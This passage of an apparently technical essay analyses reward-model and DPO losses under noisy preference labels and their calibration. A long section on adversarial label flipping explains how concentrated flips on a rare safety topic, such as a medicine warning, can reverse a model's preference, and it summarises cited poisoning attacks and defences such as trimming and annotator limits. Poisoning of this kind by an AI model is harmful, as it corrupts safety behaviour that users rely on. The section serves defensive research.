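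This rate is an average over the dataset, but the proof that follows treats it as the rate on every pair. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the famous model. If A is always listed first and the 70% of annotators who prefer B mislabel 40% of the time, the overall error rate is 28%, which is low enough that the ranking should be preserved. But A wins 58% of the labels, so any symmetric loss ranks A first.

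The main theorem is that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its learned reward, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

This guarantee is weak because it holds even when the learned rewards are far too small or far too large. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and learned rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. With beta = 1, the average true reward rises from 1 to only 1.007. Now suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, so the true reward gap is 0.04. With beta = 1 and a 50–50 reference policy, the best policy picks A 51% of the time. A sigmoid loss trained to its limit makes the policy pick A every time, which raises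 the average true reward by 0.02 but adds a KL penalty of 0.69.

The guarantee also applies to the log loss. Nishimori and colleagues prove it for any loss whose best margin has the same sign as the majority preference, and a flip rate below one half never reverses a majority. In effect, the proof assumes that the model can reach the best margin on every pair. Symmetric losses have an advantage when the model can't, but the theorem doesn't measure that advantage. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires unlimited data and a flip rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

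### What the SymPO experiments measure

The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with each digit's value as its true reward. Labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, so a 2 lost to a 1 about 27% of the time. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of the labels favour the smaller digit even before any flips. The table shows how often the trained network scored the larger digit higher on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

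| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The ramp loss beat the log loss by 12.5 points at 40% flips, but the network trained for 100 full passes over only 10,000 pairs, long enough to memorise many of the wrong labels. The log loss encourages memorisation because its gradient stays large on every label the network contradicts, while the ramp loss has zero gradient once a margin passes 1 in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that symmetric losses resist memorisation. It does little to test the theorem, which predicts no drop in accuracy for symmetric losses, because accuracy fell by at least 16 points with all three.

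The language-model experiment was closer to normal practice. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's answers with reference responses. They used only the loss from ROPO, an earlier method for noisy preferences. This loss is proportional to the log loss plus 14 times the sigmoid loss.

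| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (log) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With one epoch of training, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the log loss's results by only about five points, compared with more than 31 on MNIST. With the flips, the sigmoid loss did better than the log loss by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. It was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points without them, so resistance to the added flips explains only part of the difference. Resistance to errors in the original labels could explain some of the rest, but a loss that pushes margins further might also win more comparisons for other reasons.

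Each win rate is an average over ten sets of sampled answers, so the reported spread doesn't show how much results would vary if the models were retrained. The rDPO figures also may not be a fair test of the robust correction, because the formula in the paper's appendix adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which would make the method a rescaled form of label smoothing.

### Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss at its default setting

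Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO to be redescending. The table shows how they classify DPO losses and gives the limit of each method's gradient weight on a label as the model's probability for that label approaches zero. Dr. DPO is a variant that uses distributionally robust optimisation to handle data that differ from the training set.

| Method | Limit of the weight | Bounded? | Redescending? |
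|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | infinite | no | no |
| DPO | 1 | yes | no |
| cDPO | 1 − e | yes | no |
| rDPO | (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) | yes | no |
| Dr. DPO | 1 | yes | no |
| Hölder-DPO | 0 | yes | yes |

The entry for Dr. DPO looks wrong. The method minimises −b · log(average of p^(1/b)), where b is a setting and p is the probability the model gives each observed label. This is equivalent to minimising the average of 1 − p^(1/b), which is the tempered log loss up to a constant factor. Its gradient weight is proportional to p^(1/b) · (1 − p), which fades to zero as p approaches zero. With b = 1, Dr. DPO has the same minimiser as the sigmoid loss. Fujisawa and colleagues get a limit of 1 because they normalise the weights over only the flipped labels instead of all labels. In practice the average covers one training batch, so the protection depends on what else is in the batch. The table also omits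 the sigmoid and ramp losses, whose gradient weights fall to zero in the same way.

Hölder-DPO starts from the power family, but the version in the code is not proper in general. For a label with probability p, its loss is

−(1 + g) · p^g + g · p^(1+g).

The power family has an extra term in (1 − p)^(1+g), for the outcome that didn't happen. This term dropped out when Fujisawa and colleagues replaced a sum over possible outcomes with an average over the observed labels. They call the approximation coarse. They don't analyse how it changes the fitted probabilities, but a short calculation shows this.

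The gradient weight of the loss is g(1 + g) · p^g · (1 − p)². If a share t of annotators prefers A and the model gives A probability p, the upward and downward pushes balance when

t · p^g · (1 − p)² = (1 − t) · (1 − p)^g · p².

Rearranging gives

t/(1 − t) = (p/(1 − p))^(2−g).

For g between 0 and 2, the fitted log-odds therefore equal the true log-odds divided by 2 − g. The next table shows the result when 70% of annotators prefer A.

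| g | Fitted probability | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1 | unbounded |

The loss is strictly proper only at g = 1, where it is p² − 2p = (1 − p)² − 1, the Brier loss minus 1. At g = 2, the default, the loss is 2p³ − 3p². Its values at p and 1 − p sum to −1, so it is symmetric. Hölder-DPO at its default setting is therefore robust to uniform flips for the same reason as the sigmoid loss, and it can't recover the clean probabilities that its theory is meant to estimate.

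Above g = 2, the balance point is a maximum of the expected loss instead of a minimum, so training pushes a pair's margin away from it. The margin moves towards certainty in the majority's choice if it starts above the balance point, and towards certainty in the minority's if it starts below. With g = 4 and a 70% majority, the balance point is a margin of −0.42, so the second case applies only to pairs that start out favouring the minority's choice by more than 0.42. Only evidence from other pairs could move such a pair back across the balance point.

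### Indirect evidence on the Brier loss

Fujisawa and colleagues tested g = 1, which is the Brier loss, though they did not call it that. They trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the reviews with a sentiment model.

| g | Average sentiment reward | Estimated share of flipped labels | Precision of flagged labels |
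|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Brier) | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 (symmetric) | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The Brier loss had the lowest reward. Every loss in the table redescends, so redescending influence can't explain this. A more likely explanation is that 40% flips limit the margin a model learns under a proper loss. Even when every annotator would prefer the same response, a flexible model under the Brier loss would settle at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, while the symmetric loss would set no limit. As in Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, larger margins suit the task because the clean labels contain no real disagreement. The result is a reason to avoid an uncorrected Brier loss when flips are very common, but it doesn't show that the Brier loss ranks responses worse, or that it would do worse where people really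 disagree.

The larger experiments used g = 2, so they are further tests of a symmetric loss. Models trained on OASST1, a multilingual conversation dataset, with 40% flips had these win rates:

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO leads DPO by about five points, which is close to the sigmoid loss's lead on UltraFeedback in the SymPO experiments. Hölder-DPO was also the only method that enabled Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to win more than half its comparisons against the GPT-4 responses in a cleaned-up version of HH-RLHF. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, although the paper calls the measure a "GPT-4 win rate".

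### Removing suspect labels

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find mislabelled pairs. They estimate the share of bad labels from the spread of the model's probabilities, then remove that share, starting with the labels with the lowest p. On the original HH-RLHF, the estimate was about 25%, the same as the share of training labels with negative average margins in Wang and colleagues' study.

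The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures count labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, and neither method separates mistakes from minority opinions. Suppose every pair divides annotators 75–25 and nobody makes a mistake. A symmetric loss would push the majority's labels towards p = 1 and the minority's towards p = 0, and the contamination estimate would be 25%. If the model gave every label the same probability, the estimate would be zero however many labels were wrong. In the film-review test, where the true rate was 40%, estimates ranged from 24% to 44% depending on the choice of g. The estimates were nearly perfect on the cleaned-up version of HH-RLHF, where the researchers had added the flips.

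One of the removed labels is for a conversation in which a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker in another person's things. Both responses help, and the annotator chose the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this label as flipped because the other response is more helpful, but the annotator may have been trying to pick the less harmful one. Removing such labels could weaken a model's caution, and a general win rate might not reveal it. The researchers do acknowledge that their method treats minority views as noise, and they advise against it for uses such as deliberation.

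Removing the flagged labels improved the win rate of every method tested. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data, so a developer could use a symmetric loss to find suspect labels and then train with the log loss. But filtering doesn't recover the probabilities. If the filter removes the 30 minority labels from a 70–30 split, all the remaining labels favor the same response, and training with the log loss pushes the predicted probability of that preference toward 1 instead of 0.7.

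## Labels flipped by an adversary

Random mistakes fall on all topics and partly cancel out, but an adversary can put every false label where it does the most harm. The usual threat model lets the adversary choose up to K labels to flip, but not change the prompts or responses. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who could open fake annotator accounts, bribe real annotators or infect annotators' devices with malware. The cost of doing so limits K. Screening is difficult because preferences are subjective, so a planted label can look like an unusual opinion.

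### Why a low flip rate is no protection

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 labels includes 20 on whether a chatbot should warn against combining two medicines, and 18 of them favour the warning. An adversary reverses 12 of the 18, so only 6 of the 20 now favour it. The flip rate for the whole dataset is 0.012%. At that rate, random mistakes would reverse an average of 0.0024 labels on this topic.

The guarantees for the robust correction and for symmetric losses require a flip rate below one half on each pair, but the adversary has reversed 60% of the labels here. Even a local rate below one half can reverse the majority if the flips all go in the same direction. If the adversary flipped nine labels (45%) that favored the warning, the warning would lose 9 to 11. Random flips at 45% would also reverse some of the labels against the warning, so on average it would stay ahead by about 11 to 9.

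*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack in which an adversary flips labels on only one topic, so the reward model learns wrong preferences about that topic. Accuracy on a general test set would barely change, because few test pairs concern the topic.

### How far one flip shifts the gradient

Let v be the derivative of the margin m with respect to the model's parameters. If the reward is linear in fixed features, v is the difference between the two responses' features. A label contributes −G(m) · v to the gradient of the total loss, where G is the gradient weight. Reversing the label changes its margin to −m and its contribution to G(−m) · v, so the gradient shifts by

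(G(m) + G(−m)) · v.

Under the logistic link, G(m) = p(1 − p)² w(p). Because w is symmetric about one half, G(−m) = p²(1 − p) w(p), and the shift simplifies to

p(1 − p) w(p) · v.

The table gives the factor in front of v for four proper rules.

| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | 1.00 | 1.67 | 5.03 |
| Log loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power family, g = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
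| Brier loss | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit by the same amount whatever the model's predicted probability p. The shift for the Brier loss is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half and shrinks as the model becomes confident.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the log-loss result for log-linear DPO, where the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising constant. It also gives a similar identity for linear reward models. The result makes attacks easier to plan, but it also lets a developer calculate before training how much harm each flip could do. In a deep network the log-loss factor is still 1, but v changes as the network learns.

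The same calculation shows a weakness in robust DPO, which corrects the log loss for an assumed flip rate e. The correction multiplies the shift from each flip by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 2.5 when e is 0.3. This amplification cancels out on average when flips are random, but it may not when an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

### When the Brier loss helps

The small Brier factor weakens honest labels on a pair as much as flipped ones. It therefore protects against flipped labels only when labels on other pairs, where the model is less certain, keep the parameters from moving.

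A reward model gives a solution a reward of θ for each correct step. In 950 pairs, one solution has one more correct step than the other, and 88% of labels favour it. In another 50 pairs, one solution has four more correct steps, and every label favours it. Training starts from θ = 0. The table shows the fitted θ after 50 of the 1,000 labels are flipped, either by an adversary or at random.

| Reversed labels | Log loss | Brier loss |
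|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 50 at random | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| All 50 four-step pairs | 0.75 | 1.99 |
| 50 one-step labels that favoured the extra step | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Under the log loss, the adversary's best attack lowers θ by 1.24, about three times as much as random flips do. That attack is useless under the Brier loss because the model has already learned from the one-step pairs that four extra steps should win. An adversary who knows that the developer uses the Brier loss can still flip one-step labels, but this lowers θ by only 0.42.

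### When flips dominate a rare topic

The labels on the two medicines get no such support if no other comparison bears on the topic. When 6 of 20 labels favour the warning, a flexible model gives the warning a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.90 under any strictly proper rule.

The remedies for random noise make this case worse. If the developer assumes a 10% flip rate, both the error term and the robust correction lower the fitted probability from 0.30 to 0.25. A symmetric loss pushes that probability towards zero. Filtering out the labels to which the trained model assigns the lowest probability would then remove the six honest labels that remain.

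### The start of training

While margins are near zero, the Brier loss gives labels the same relative influence as the log loss does, so it can't yet discount flipped labels. If the flipped labels outweigh the honest ones in some direction, the model starts learning the adversary's preference, and the Brier loss may later discount honest labels as outliers.

Robust losses cause a different problem for image classifiers early in training. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) found that four such losses underfit CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and that two of them, including the absolute error, did not converge. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) traces severe underfitting to the tiny weights that some losses give to examples at the start of training. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023) shows that with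 1,000 classes, an untrained network's outputs rarely fall in the region where these losses have useful gradients.

This matters less for preference labels because there are only two outcomes. The absolute error has a gradient weight of p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 if an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes but 0.25 if there are only two. A reward model can start learning under a robust loss, but it may learn the wrong thing. Training on a small trusted dataset first would help the model give less weight to implausible labels later, though only on topics that the trusted data cover.

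### How few flips are enough

Wu and colleagues flipped preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful responses are, and used it to train a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. They tried to make the lowest-scoring response outscore the others, or the highest-scoring one fall below them. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90, achieved a 100% success rate for both aims, with little loss of test accuracy.

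They also measured the effect on a policy trained with the corrupted reward. Without an attack, the policy chose the adversary's target response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and to 99% with 5% flipped. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of the compute it required.

Wu and colleagues attribute the high success rate partly to the dataset, which reuses a limited set of prompts and responses. Because many comparisons involve nearly the same response, a few flips reinforce one another. Attacks on simulated robots needed far more flipped labels. In two of the three robot tasks, the best attack for promoting a bad outcome succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% of labels flipped.

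Yang and colleagues give a similar theoretical reason. Flips in different directions partly cancel, so the combined effect of K flips may grow only with the square root of K, while flips in the same direction add up fully. They use this to derive conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach a given target. In a small test of log-linear DPO with 50 comparisons, seven flips produced a policy about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the adversary's target. The researchers had chosen a target that seven flips could reach, so the test shows how closely an attack can steer a policy but not how many flips a typical target needs.

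Having many labels per feature can help an adversary. When a linear reward model reaches its minimum log loss, the labels affect the result only through one weighted sum for each feature. If labels greatly outnumber features, many sets of flips give the same sums, and an adversary can choose a set with few flips. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) found that an adversary could get the same result with fewer flips on synthetic data once labels outnumbered features by about five to one.

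They also tested an attack that makes chatbots write longer answers. Flipping 5% of the labels in HH-RLHF made Llama-2-13B's answers 163% longer on average. An optimised version of the attack used 20% fewer flips and still made answers 127% longer. They trained the whole model with DPO, so the reduction in flips was not limited to the linear case, although the effect was weaker.

An adversary needs fewer flips than added labels to overturn a majority, because each flip removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one. Overturning an 18–2 majority takes 9 flips or 17 added labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for adversaries who add comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number required grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

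Two results differ on whether DPO is easier to attack than RLHF, but they concern different attacks and may both be right. Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest that DPO stays closer to the reference policy than RLHF does when the adversary's target is far from that policy. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports eliciting harmful behaviour from DPO models by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. Backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, required at least 4% against methods based on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

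Larger models and datasets are not a reliable defence. *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found that models with more parameters were not always more resistant to poisoned preferences. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. Its experiments covered pretraining and fine-tuning, but I expect the same for a rare topic in preference data, because adding labels on other topics does not counteract the adversary's labels on that topic.

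### Removing the labels that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the constant shift to defend log-linear DPO. Each comparison's score is the size of the shift that flipping its label would cause, s = beta · ‖v‖. The score is the same whichever response won, so an adversary can't change it by flipping the label. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

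Suppose there are N comparisons, and let d be the highest score left after trimming. At most K of the remaining labels are flipped, and each shifts the total gradient by at most d. The surviving attack can therefore shift the average gradient by at most

Kd / (N − K).

Trimming also discards information from honest labels, which biases the gradient even without an attack. Yang and colleagues bound this bias by (Kd + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores. Adding the two bounds gives a guarantee against any choice of K flips.

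However, this guarantee is weaker than the one for plain DPO. Without trimming, K flips shift the average gradient by at most S/N, and the guarantee with trimming adds two terms to S/N. In the example with 1,000 pairs, with beta set to 1, the limits are 0.20 without trimming and 0.30 with it. Yang and colleagues also give a sharper bound that uses the actual bias from trimming, and Trim-K can improve on plain DPO if that bias is small. They state that their bounds do not rank the methods.

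Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but reduces the weight of the top K by score. The comparison ranked r among these gets a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ controls how gradual the reduction is. A small τ approaches Trim-K and a large one approaches ordinary DPO. Both Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K can be combined with a quadratic penalty that keeps the parameters near those of the reference policy.

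Combining the log loss with Trim-K (K = 50) would give the same θ as the Brier loss in each row of the earlier table. But Trim-K always removes the four-step pairs, because flips there could do the most harm, while the Brier loss discounts their labels only if they contradict the model.

### How the defences performed

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, using features from a small frozen language model. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or to steer the policy towards a chosen target. The table gives each policy's KL divergence from the one plain DPO learned on clean labels, so lower is better. WDPO is a DPO variant for data whose distribution may shift.

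| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
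| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. The researchers set its noise parameter e to the true flip rate of 0.3, so a bad estimate of that rate can't explain the failure. At that setting, the correction makes the shift from each flipped label 2.5 times as large, and the targeted flips all served the same aim.

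Yang and colleagues did not test the Brier loss. The closest substitute is Dr. DPO, which has the same minimiser as the sigmoid loss at the setting they used. The shift caused by a flip contains the factor 2p(1 − p) for both the Brier and sigmoid losses, yet Dr. DPO did much worse than plain DPO against flips chosen by an adversary. Yang and colleagues suggest that once a model fits the attacked labels, the unflipped labels look difficult and get less weight. Dr. DPO's result without flips is odd, because a symmetric loss normally settles at larger margins than the log loss.

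Trim-K did well when the adversary flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many honest ones, and did slightly worse than plain DPO. The penalty alone lowered the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it only a little further, to 0.118. WDPO did best against the targeted attack but moved 0.096 away from the clean policy even without flips. A method that learns less from its labels is harder to mislead, but divergence does not measure how good its answers are.

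With 5% targeted flips, a more plausible budget, the penalty did more harm than the attack. On a smaller sample of HH-RLHF, the divergence was 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.039 for each method with a penalty. At 30%, it was 0.120 for plain DPO and about 0.07 with the penalty. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how large an attack to expect. When Yang and colleagues chose K by validation, they compared candidates with a policy trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack would not have.

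Yang and colleagues also tried a small neural network on top of frozen features. With 30% targeted flips, Trim-K with the penalty again outperformed the penalty alone by 0.115 to 0.141, while Trim-K alone did worse than plain DPO. Their guarantees don't cover this case, because the shift caused by a flip changes during training.

### Limiting annotators and auditing sources

A loss function treats labels as separate observations, but an adversary's labels come from a common source. Developers who record who supplied each label can use this fact, for example by limiting how many labels each annotator can supply on a topic. On the topic of the two medicines, overturning the 18–2 majority takes nine flips, so a limit of two labels per annotator means the adversary needs at least five accounts instead of one.

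The limit has to apply within each topic. If nobody may supply more than 1% of a dataset of 100,000 labels, one annotator can still supply 1,000, which is 50 times as many as this topic has. Counting labels also understates the risk. Kusaka and colleagues show that an untrusted annotator with k labels may be able to produce reward models that a naive method would need far more than k flips to produce. Limits on individual annotators don't stop an adversary who controls many accounts or the company that employs the annotators, so a developer may also need to limit each company's share.

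Audits work best when they focus on labels with unusual influence. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined leaderboards that rank chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. The method for finding such votes took less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about 50,000 votes. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed prompts, were more robust. Estimates of influence would be less exact for a neural reward model, which has far more parameters than a leaderboard.

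Looking for suspicious labels without checking their source or collecting new ones is less promising. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that detecting poisoned preferences was ineffective, and Pathmanathan and colleagues report that their attacks evaded existing anomaly detection methods. *Best-of-Venom* did find that using separate data to train the reward model and fine-tune the language model reduced the attack's effect.

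With independent relabelling, the developer doesn't have to recognise a false label by its appearance. Checking the 20 medicine labels with new annotators would cost little, and a change from 30% to 90% support would be hard to attribute to chance. The developer could then check other labels from the same accounts. Changing the loss can't protect a topic where the adversary has the majority, so I would spend an audit budget on rarely compared topics where a wrong preference could do serious harm. Elsewhere, I would use a redescending loss to limit the effect of implausible flips.

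## Calibration, and why finite data make rewards overconfident

A reward model can be badly overconfident even when every label is honest. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, and a single label looks the same as unanimous agreement among annotators. Strict properness does little to prevent this overconfidence, because it describes what a model learns from unlimited labels.

### Calibrated to what?

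A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, the first response should win 80% of the time.

Whether a reward model is calibrated depends on which outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and annotators mistakenly reverse one label in ten. A then wins 74% of the recorded labels, 80% of the judgements people meant to give, and every majority vote. The corresponding reward margins are 1.05, 1.39 and infinity. A model that predicts 80% is slightly overconfident about the next recorded label and underconfident about the majority verdict. Benchmarks such as RewardBench store one verdict per pair, so a model that correctly predicts the share of people who prefer each response can look underconfident on them.

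Measuring calibration to the share of people who agree requires several annotators per pair or a substitute. As a substitute, *CHARM* (2025) compares how often a reward model prefers one chatbot's answers to another's with the win rate implied by the two chatbots' Chatbot Arena ratings. This can expose a bias towards a particular chatbot, but a reward model could match overall win rates and still be wrong about individual pairs.

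*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise calibration also doesn't guarantee calibration for choices among more than two responses. In one of its examples, people rank three responses in all six orders equally often. A model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model correctly predicts 50–50 odds for every pair, but it gives response 2 a 1/6 chance of coming first instead of 1/3. A Bradley-Terry model can't make this particular mistake, because 50–50 odds on every pair force all three rewards to be equal.

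### Calibration and discrimination

A model that answers "50%" to every question about a pair is perfectly calibrated and useless. It lacks discrimination, the ability to tell apart pairs with different outcomes. In 1973 Murphy showed that the average Brier loss separates the two qualities:

Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the terms, we group the pairs that received the same prediction. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's prediction and its observed frequency, so zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, so higher is better. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall frequency. For preference pairs, o depends on which response comes first. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts every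 test pair in both orders when it measures calibration. This makes o exactly one half and the uncertainty term 0.25.

In the next table, 90% of annotators agree on half of the pairs and 60% agree on the other half. The third model predicts these shares exactly, and the fourth has the same margins multiplied by three.

| Probability given to the favourite | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss |
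|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every pair | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 75% on every pair | 75% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 0 | 0.085 | 0.165 |
| 99.9% and 77% | 75% | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.185 |

The second and fourth models have almost the same Brier loss for different reasons. Dividing the fourth model's margins by three would make that model as good as the third. No such rescaling can help the second model, because its margins don't distinguish contentious pairs from clear ones.

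Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. They sort predictions into bins, often ten, and average the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE of the first three models is zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can score well on binned measures even if it gives the same answer to every input, while the Brier loss usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside a measure of discrimination.

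### One label per pair

Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in every pair in a dataset, and each pair has one label. A flexible model that trains for long enough will give every recorded label a probability close to 1, say 0.99. A second annotator judging the same pairs would agree with the recorded labels only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the model's average log loss on the second annotator's labels would be 1.94. A model that always answers 50% would score 0.69, and one that predicted the true shares would score 0.61.

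The log loss and the Brier loss both make rewards overconfident on finite data, because each is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, which is 0 or 1 for a pair with one label. Under the logistic link, a probability of 0 or 1 requires an infinite margin, so the margin keeps growing as long as training continues.

How fast it grows does depend on the loss. Consider gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent in which the margin m rises at a speed equal to the gradient weight. Let s be the training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under the log loss,

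dm/ds = 1/(1 + exp(m)), which gives exp(m) + m = s + 1 if m starts at zero.

For large s, m is therefore close to ln s. Under the Brier loss, the gradient weight 2p(1 − p)² is about 2 · exp(−2m) for large margins, so exp(2m) approaches 4s and m approaches ½ ln(4s).

| Training time s | Margin, log loss | Probability | Margin, Brier loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
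| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 2.83 | 0.944 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 5.28 | 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 7.60 | 0.9995 |

The Brier loss takes about 50 times as long as the log loss to reach a margin of 5.28. Some of the delay arises because the Brier gradient is half as large at the start. Doubling the Brier loss's learning rate to compensate would eventually add 0.35 to the margin. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam and similar optimisers divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so their steps shrink much less as the gradient fades, and the Brier loss could lose much of the advantage of slower margin growth.

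A real reward model also uses the same parameters for every pair, so the labels on similar pairs limit the reward differences it can learn. In a linear model with few features, contradictory labels usually stop those differences from growing. A network with billions of parameters trained on 80,000 pairs can often fit every label, including the mistaken ones.

### IPO's answer

The same growth occurs in DPO. If a pair has only one label, an infinite margin minimizes the loss for every value of beta. The best policy therefore gives the losing response zero probability, and beta no longer limits how far the policy moves. A separate reward model avoids this only if something keeps its rewards finite.

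The designers of IPO, the DPO variant with a squared loss, wanted to prevent this. In DPO's units and up to a constant factor, the IPO loss is

(m − ½)².

If a share t of annotators prefers A, the best margin under IPO is t − ½. A unanimous pair gets a margin of ½, which multiplies the policy's odds of A by exp(0.5/beta), or 148 when beta is 0.1, so beta limits the policy even when the data contain no disagreement. With a 70–30 split and the same beta, IPO multiplies the odds by about 7 and DPO by about 4,800.

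This makes the margin finite but not a good estimate. IPO gives the same target to a pair with one label and to a pair with 100 unanimous labels, although the second is much stronger evidence. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticizes direct methods such as DPO for treating recorded labels as deterministic, even though people's preferences vary with time and context. IPO also treats labels as deterministic, but its response to them is less extreme.

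The squared loss also creates conflicts between honest labels. If everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, IPO's target for each of the three gaps is ½, but the first two must add up to the third. The loss is smallest when the first two gaps are 1/3 and the third is 2/3, so the labels comparing A with C reduce a correct margin. The squared loss also has an unbounded gradient, which is a drawback when some labels are wrong.

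### Three other ways to stop the growth

Developers who keep the log loss can stop training early, penalise large weights or rescale the rewards afterwards. These remedies respond differently to the number of labels per pair. The table shows the margins they produce for three pairs with 1, 10 and 100 labels, all unanimous. Each pair has its own parameter, and each remedy is set to give the first pair a margin of 1.63, or a probability of 0.84.

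| Remedy | 1 label | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
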